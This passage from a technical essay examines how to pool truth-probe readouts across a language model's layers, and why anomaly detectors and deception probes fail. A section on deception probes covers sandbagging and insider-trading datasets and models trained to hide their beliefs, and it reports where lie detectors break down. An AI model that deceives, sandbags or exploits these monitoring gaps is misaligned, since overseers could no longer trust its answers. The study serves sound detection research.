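*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) argues that no fixed depth is reliable and adapts the correction to each question. When one model was asked what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name, an intermediate layer favoured the correct answer, that cats can't ask, but the final layer favoured "catnip". If the final layer is uncertain and the candidate answers' scores move in several independent directions across layers, the method can use the layer where one answer leads most clearly. It improved results for all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average. With two candidates, though, the scores can move in only one direction. The choice between mixing in late evidence and returning to an earlier state then depends only on the model's weights, so for a given model it is the same for every yes-or-no question.

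Another of Ranade's examples shows why the labels need checking. The answer labeled true is that a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, but a gin and tonic is made with gin. The late layers therefore correctly reject that answer, although the one they predict instead, that the two are not both drinks, is also false.

### How much contamination a pool can take

A small calculation shows how many output-tracking layers each pooling rule can tolerate. Suppose a statement is true, the truth-tracking layers give it log-odds of +1 (a probability of 0.73), and the output-tracking layers give it −3 (0.05). It is plausible that the second group is more confident, since late layers often strengthen the answer the model is about to give. If f is the share of output-tracking layers, the average log-odds are

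(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−3) = 1 − 4f.

This is negative once f exceeds 25%, so the logarithmic pool classifies the statement as false. The linear pool is 0.73(1 − f) + 0.05f, which falls below 0.5 once f exceeds 34%. The median depends only on which group is larger, so it falls below 0.5 once f exceeds 50%.

The thresholds depend on how confident the output-tracking layers are. In every row of this table, the truth-tracking layers give +1.

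| Log-odds from output-tracking layers | Logarithmic pool fails above | Linear pool fails above | Median fails above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 65% | 50% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| −9 | 10% | 32% | 50% |

As the output-tracking layers become more confident, the logarithmic pool's threshold falls towards zero, while the linear pool's never drops below 32%. The median is the worst of the three when the output-tracking layers are less confident than the others, because it ignores confidence. A trimmed mean of the log-odds is a compromise. Dropping the highest and lowest fifth of the layers before averaging raises the threshold in the third row from 25% to 35%.

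With an even prior, extremizing doesn't change these thresholds, so the multiplicative pool fails at the same point as the logarithmic one. Fitting the weights on truthful answers doesn't prevent this failure either, because the layers that track the output are accurate on those answers.

If only the last of the five readouts in the example follows the output, the share is 20% and all three rules still favour the true answer, with a median of 0.70. Real shares may be much larger. Halawi and colleagues removed 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers, or 43%. In one of Jayabahu's Llama models, the ally-trained probes were almost perfectly reversed at layer 18 and still nearly so at layer 32, the last. If all the layers between them were reversed too, the share was 47%. With log-odds of +1 and −3, only the median would still favour the true answer at shares that large.

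Even the median works only if truth-tracking layers outnumber all the others combined. Suppose 30% of the layers are early ones that assign a probability of 0.5, 40% track the truth and 30% track the output. The median is then 0.5, and both averages favour the false answer. Dropping the early layers first gives the truth-tracking layers a four-to-three majority. The median then favours the true answer, but both averages still favour the false one.

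### What the axioms allow

In the table, the logarithmic pool is the easiest to overturn when the output-tracking layers are confident. One reason to prefer it to the linear pool is external Bayesianity, the requirement that updating before pooling give the same result as updating after.

For questions with two answers, the median of the layers' log-odds protects against layers that follow the output and is also externally Bayesian, because updating on shared information adds the same constant to every layer's log-odds and therefore to the median. The median also preserves unanimity and depends only on the probabilities given to the statement itself. This agrees with Dietrich and List's point that external Bayesianity and unanimity do not single out the logarithmic pool.

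With three or more answers, the median can give different results depending on whether an answer is ruled out before or after pooling. Suppose three layers give three answers the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for each answer is 0.3, so each gets one third after rescaling. If the third answer is then ruled out, the first has a probability of 0.50. But if every layer rules out the third answer before pooling, the first has a median of 0.67. A researcher who uses the median should therefore fix the list of permitted answers beforehand and restrict every layer to it.

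On two-answer questions with normally distributed noise, the median is less precise than the mean, but the loss affects only the noise that layers do not share. With 32 layers and the error correlation of 0.59 estimated earlier, the median's variance is only about 1% larger than the mean's, which is consistent with the small disadvantage that *HalluTracer* measured on ordinary statements.

The stronger objection to the logarithmic pool is that it gives confident readouts extra influence, which calibration on truthful answers does not justify. A probe that tracks the output can be perfectly calibrated on Alice's questions and still give Bob's false answers a probability of 0.95.

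Choosing a single layer, which Elkin and Pettigrew would call a dictatorial pool, satisfies two axioms that all other linear pools fail. It is externally Bayesian, and it always preserves independence, meaning that if every readout treats two statements as unrelated, so does the pool. It does violate the ban on dictators, which Elkin and Pettigrew defend mainly on the grounds that a pool should summarise the opinions of a whole group or act on its behalf. Like every other linear pool, it also fails their requirement that no member should expect to lose from a bet at the group's price. A researcher has no obligation to represent every layer or to protect layers from expected losses. This argument applies to the Earliest Informative Layer rule, which fixes the layer in advance, but not to methods that pick a different layer for each question.

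### Disagreement as a warning

Instead of resolving a disagreement between layers, one can use it to decide when to distrust the model. Mallen and colleagues tried this by listing the log-odds from all the layers' probes as one vector x for each question. They computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and then measured how unusual a new vector was by its Mahalanobis distance,

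√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance accounts for which layers normally agree. Suppose two layers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on the trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9. If both give +2, the distance is 1.0. If one gives +2 and the other −2, the distance is 4.5, because that combination is rare even though each value is ordinary by itself.

The detector needs no examples of false answers. Its average AUROC for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's was up to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to perfect on most of the datasets where the models had clearly learned to treat Bob differently.

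The fixed names made this task too easy, because a detector only had to notice that "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, repeated the test with varied names for each role and different names for training and testing. The detector built on probe outputs did significantly worse, although a good truth probe should ignore names. Detectors that used the raw activations of Mistral 7B did better, with an average AUROC of 0.87, or 0.94 when they could also use the unlabelled test questions.

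In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the work to Llama 3.1 8B, where the method that had scored 0.94 on Mistral scored 0.79. They concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

EleutherAI's figures also suggest that these detectors respond more to Bob's way of answering than to false answers. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.87 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.86 where they differ. A detector that responded to conflict between truth and output should not have flagged the first group. A warning that the model has switched to an unreliable method is still useful, but it does not mean that a particular answer is wrong.

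Some recent detectors compare predictions more directly. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a probe's confidence as the score and makes it negative if the probe disagrees with the model's output. A probe with 90% confidence thus scores +0.9 when it agrees with the output and −0.9 when it disagrees. On a task that required tracking which items in a prompt belong together, this score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 in eight models. When the models were wrong, the probes were right 47 to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The score would fail with a probe that tracks the output, because the probe would agree with false answers and give them high scores.

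*TriLens* (2026) measures how spread out the logit-lens prediction is at three points in every layer and trains a small network on the results. It had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the disagreement between the parts of a layer did not improve the network's predictions, and the most informative depth varied across combinations. The DRIFT detector in *PARALLAX* (2026) instead uses differences between the activations of four layers, from 60% to 85% of the way through the model.

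*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) treats a sharp reversal between neighbouring layers' predictions as a sign of a false answer. That assumption fails when the reversal corrects an earlier prediction, as happened when models followed an instruction to avoid a word.

The spread of predictions across layers depends on the fraction f of layers that follow the output. If the two groups of layers give log-odds of +1 and −3, the standard deviation across layers is 4√(f(1 − f)). This is 1.7 when a quarter of the layers follow the output, 2 when half do, and zero when all do, so spread can't detect a failure present in every layer. *HalluTracer* found that adding the range of the layer scores to their average hardly helped on ordinary statements, where most of the probes presumably track the same thing. A fairer test would use models that answer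 falsely while some of their layers still track the truth.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

A researcher can also report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, an approach Elkin and Pettigrew discuss as imprecise pooling. One version keeps only the original opinions, and another keeps every weighted average of them. For the five readouts, the second version gives the range from 0.20 to 0.85.

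This range shows whether the choice of weights matters. With two possible answers, every linear or logarithmic pool lies between the lowest and highest readouts, whatever the weights. If the whole range is above 0.5, every weighting gives the answer "true". If the range includes 0.5, as it does here, the answer depends on which layers one trusts, and it may be sensible to check the statement another way.

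The range also avoids the conflict between the linear pool's axioms and external Bayesianity. If only 30% of new statements are true instead of half, the corrected range is 0.10 to 0.71, whether we correct every readout before taking the range or correct the two ends of the original range. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, keeping every weighted average of the opinions satisfies all their axioms except the preservation of independence, and keeping only the original opinions satisfies that one too.

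Neither version can discount a bad source. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert who reports an extreme opinion without good grounds and stretches the group's range to something like 0.01 to 0.99. Similarly, if some layers give log-odds of +1 and the rest give −3, the range is 0.05 to 0.73 whether one layer out of 32 follows the output or 31 do. Dropping the highest and lowest tenths of the readouts would keep a single odd layer from widening the range, but the range would no longer cover every possible weighting.

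It is also hard to tell from labelled statements which way of constructing ranges is better. Elkin and Pettigrew cite several proofs that no score for imprecise probabilities can be proper in the way the quadratic and logarithmic scores are for single probabilities. A researcher can still measure how often the range falls entirely on the wrong side of 0.5, and how often it includes 0.5 and so leaves the question open.

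## Errors that every layer shares

Suppose all five layers give a false statement a probability of 0.9. Any pooling rule that preserves unanimity, such as the linear pool, the logarithmic pool or the median, also returns 0.9. The multiplicative pool doesn't preserve unanimity, and with an even prior it does worse, returning 0.99998.

Dropping the axiom doesn't help much. A pool depends only on the readouts, so if every layer also gives 0.9 to some true statements, no rule can separate those from the false ones. If only 70% of such statements are true, a rule fitted on labelled statements might return 0.70, which is better calibrated but still classifies the false statements as true.

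### What averaging leaves behind

Take a class of statements, such as common misconceptions. Let each readout's error be a bias b, which is the same for every layer, plus a deviation that averages zero over the class. If the deviations have variance v and any two have correlation r, then for n layers

expected squared error of the average = b² + v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average's error is b plus the average deviation. Squaring it gives b², a cross term whose expected value is zero, and the square of the average deviation. The expected value of that square is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which is the second term of the formula.

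Only this second term can fall as layers are added. The readouts in the table are 0.2 too high on average. Their deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the correlation estimated earlier for one of *HalluTracer*'s Llama models.

| Layers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0272 | 0.0672 |
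| 32 | 0.0400 | 0.0245 | 0.0645 |
| No limit | 0.0400 | 0.0240 | 0.0640 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same variance formula to committees. In its example, the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9. Together they reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, although their random noise falls to 29% of a single evaluator's.

If the layers have different biases, b is the average of them, so biases in opposite directions cancel.

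Whether a shared error counts as bias or as correlation depends on which statements you average over. Suppose the readouts are 0.2 too high on half of all statements and 0.2 too low on the other half. Over all statements, the bias is zero, but the shared error raises the correlation between layers from 0.6 to 0.8. Under either description, the mean squared error that no number of layers can remove is 0.064. A mixed test set can therefore show no bias even though the layers are badly biased on misconceptions.

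### Condorcet's theorem in reverse

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and approaches certainty. If the probability is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less reliable, and the best jury has one member.

Take five independent readouts that are each right 40% of the time on some class of questions. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

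10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32.

With 31 such readouts, the majority would be right only about 13% of the time.

Pooling can do this damage while improving accuracy overall. Suppose each of the five readouts is right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Taking the majority answer then raises overall accuracy from 80.5% for a single readout to 90.8%, but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 40% to 32%.

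Real layers are not independent, which limits both the harm and the benefit of majority voting. If all five layers always erred on the same questions, the majority would be right on 40% of the misleading ones, just like a single layer.

### Wrong labels and stand-ins for truth

Probes on different layers usually train on the same labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that such a probe learns to predict the label, whether or not the label is correct. The data they used included the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

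Random labelling mistakes mostly make probes less confident, but systematic ones can teach every layer's probe the same error. Suppose 5 of 100 training statements are common misconceptions that the labellers marked as true. A probe that detects what people commonly believe matches all 100 labels, while a probe that detects the truth matches only 95. Training therefore favours the belief probe at every layer where the activations represent common belief.

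Deception is even harder to label, because the labeller has to establish what the model believed. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first labelled answers as lies using signs such as a change of answer under pressure. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of these labels were for answers that had shifted towards the user's opinion, where the researchers had initially counted random variation as lying.

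Correct labels would not fully solve the problem. People can label only statements they can check, and for those statements truth nearly coincides with other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these instead of truth would have scored well on their data.

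Training each layer's probe on different statements would probably not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried this with pairs of probes on different models. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by only 0.043 for logistic probes, and not at all for probes based on the difference between class averages.

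Levinstein and Herrmann also found an error that the layers shared. They trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B, using affirmative statements about several topics, and tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

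| Layer (of 60) | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

They did not pool the layers. If the three probes had erred independently on the negated facts, a majority vote would have been right 33% of the time, less often than any single probe.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the language model rather than the probes when probes fail on negated statements. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is good evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although an AUROC just above 0.5 counted as a success. Pooling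 predictions across layers is unlikely to help in weaker models, because if the model has no consistent representation of truth, probes on its other layers won't find one either.

### Features more prominent than truth

Training without labels avoids labelling mistakes. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give the "yes" and "no" versions of each question probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

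(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The second term rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave this consistently. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for the models' preference for one answer.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can satisfy this objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and does the reverse for all others. Truth is therefore only one of many solutions, and the one that training finds depends on which is easiest to detect in the activations.

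To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the reviews by the added word, as did two other label-free methods. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues mainly used layer 30 of 80, but they often saw similar results at other layers, so averaging over layers would probably not have helped.

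Levinstein and Herrmann had the same difficulty with plain statements and their negations. At all three late layers of LLaMA 30B, contrast-consistent probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57% accurate. At two of the layers, the probes gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, so they had learned to detect negation. Burns and colleagues subtract each version's average activation to prevent this, but it didn't work here. Levinstein and Herrmann add that stricter consistency requirements would not single out truth, because the property of being both true and commonly believed also obeys the laws of probability.

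### Probes in a new setting

A shortcut that is harmless in one setting can cause errors in another. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes trained to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In 2026, another researcher reused three of the paper's datasets, which covered role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), to train probes on five smaller Llama and Gemma models. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing ranked sandbagging answers in nearly the reverse order, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

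The setup may explain some of this. The 70-billion-parameter model had written all the answers, so the smaller models were only reading them. The role-playing answers were free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers were multiple choice. In a follow-up on one of the Llama models, the AUROC for that transfer was 0.221 when the probe averaged activations over the whole answer and 0.577 when it used only the last four tokens.

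*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but that it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the AUROC back to 0.979–0.983 on styles the probes had not seen, so narrow training data caused most of the failure on new styles. Kumar also concluded that using the wrong layer did not explain why probes failed to transfer between kinds of deception.

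Both the cross-dataset test and Kumar's study examine how probes transfer to new settings, not how to pool their predictions. Averaging would help if probes on different layers failed in different ways in the new setting, but probes trained on the same narrow data can easily learn the same shortcut. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that a probe's most heavily weighted directions seem to encode surface features of its training set. According to *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, the instructions used to produce the training data explain 70% of a deception probe's performance.

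Access to the whole network does not seem to solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether an answer was a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help, whereas adding more styles did help in Kumar's work. Perhaps it is easier to learn to ignore style than to learn what different lies have in common.

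Lies are even harder to detect in models trained to hide their beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 such models. The three that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the model's written reasoning, still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

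### What unanimity is worth

Whether agreement among all the layers should raise confidence depends on how likely mistakes in one layer are to be repeated in others. Agreement between two doctors on a dose raises confidence when they arrive at it independently.

Suppose five readouts are each right 80% of the time, the prior is even, and all five call a statement true. Let s be the probability that they are copies of a single readout on this question, and assume they are otherwise independent. The odds that the statement is true are then

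[0.8s + 0.8⁵(1 − s)] / [0.2s + 0.2⁵(1 − s)].

The table gives the resulting probability for five layers, and for 32 layers that all agree.

| Chance that the layers are copies | Five layers agree | 32 layers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Agreement among more layers is stronger evidence if the layers err independently, but not if they all copy one error. With even a small chance of copying, agreement among 32 layers supports a statement less than agreement among five does. Thirty-two independent readouts that are each right 80% of the time would all be right on fewer than one question in a thousand. If all 32 agree, they are therefore almost certainly copies, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single readout. Real layers are neither perfect copies nor independent, so the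 true effect is more gradual.

Panels of language models that judge text show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an effective number of 2.18. All nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A unanimous verdict was therefore right at least 85% of the time, which is useful, but a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges would be almost certain to be right.

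### How to expose a shared error

The readouts can't reveal an error they all share, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The most direct source is labels that someone else produced in a different way, such as by measurement instead of by asking people. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build such a reference set share the judges' biases, estimates of the shared error will be wrong without any sign of it.

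Sometimes a unanimous answer counts as an error only because the label is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer to seven exam questions. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. All 37 models failed 160 questions, and the key was usually right. Still, a label is worth checking when nearly all predictions agree on a different answer.

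Negated questions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair a claim such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. If two probes both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct answers. Suppose two probes both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs and both reject it in the other 4, the test reveals 6 shared errors and misses 4.

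In practice, the test often misses more. On three datasets, it revealed only 5 to 39% of the false claims that two models' probes both classified as true. Gorbett and colleagues had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which makes their answers consistent without making them correct. The test works better on probes trained only on affirmative statements, like Levinstein and Herrmann's. Judging by the accuracies at layer 60, that probe must have labeled a fact and its negation the same way in at least roughly 40% of cases.

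Rewording a prompt is another easy test. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes on Chinchilla became more accurate on questions about misconceptions when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation. A probe that detects what the model knows should not depend on such an instruction. Removing Alice's opinion from the movie prompts would have exposed that error too.

A different elicitation method can help if it fails for different reasons. Contrast-consistent search has little in common with a method that finds the direction in which activations vary most, yet the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so comparing them with the label-free probes would have revealed the problem.

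Other language models are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that three leading models from different providers, each right 91 to 93% of the time as a judge, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared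 with Claude models, but one of its comparisons used only 12 questions that both models missed, too few for statistical significance.

Reading other models' activations instead of their answers does not make the errors more independent. If two readers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

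Two readers with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on at most 5% in any case. Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors for pairs of 15 open models. When they matched how often each reader labeled claims true, two models' outputs both labeled 13.3% of false claims true, compared with 9.1% for two probes. The probes shared fewer errors only because each was more accurate, since the correlation was slightly higher for probes (0.28) than for outputs (0.25). Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families than within them.

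A second model is most useful for catching errors that only the first model makes. For example, it would not have learned the faulty rules that researchers trained into the quirky models, but it may well have learned the same misconceptions from the same websites.
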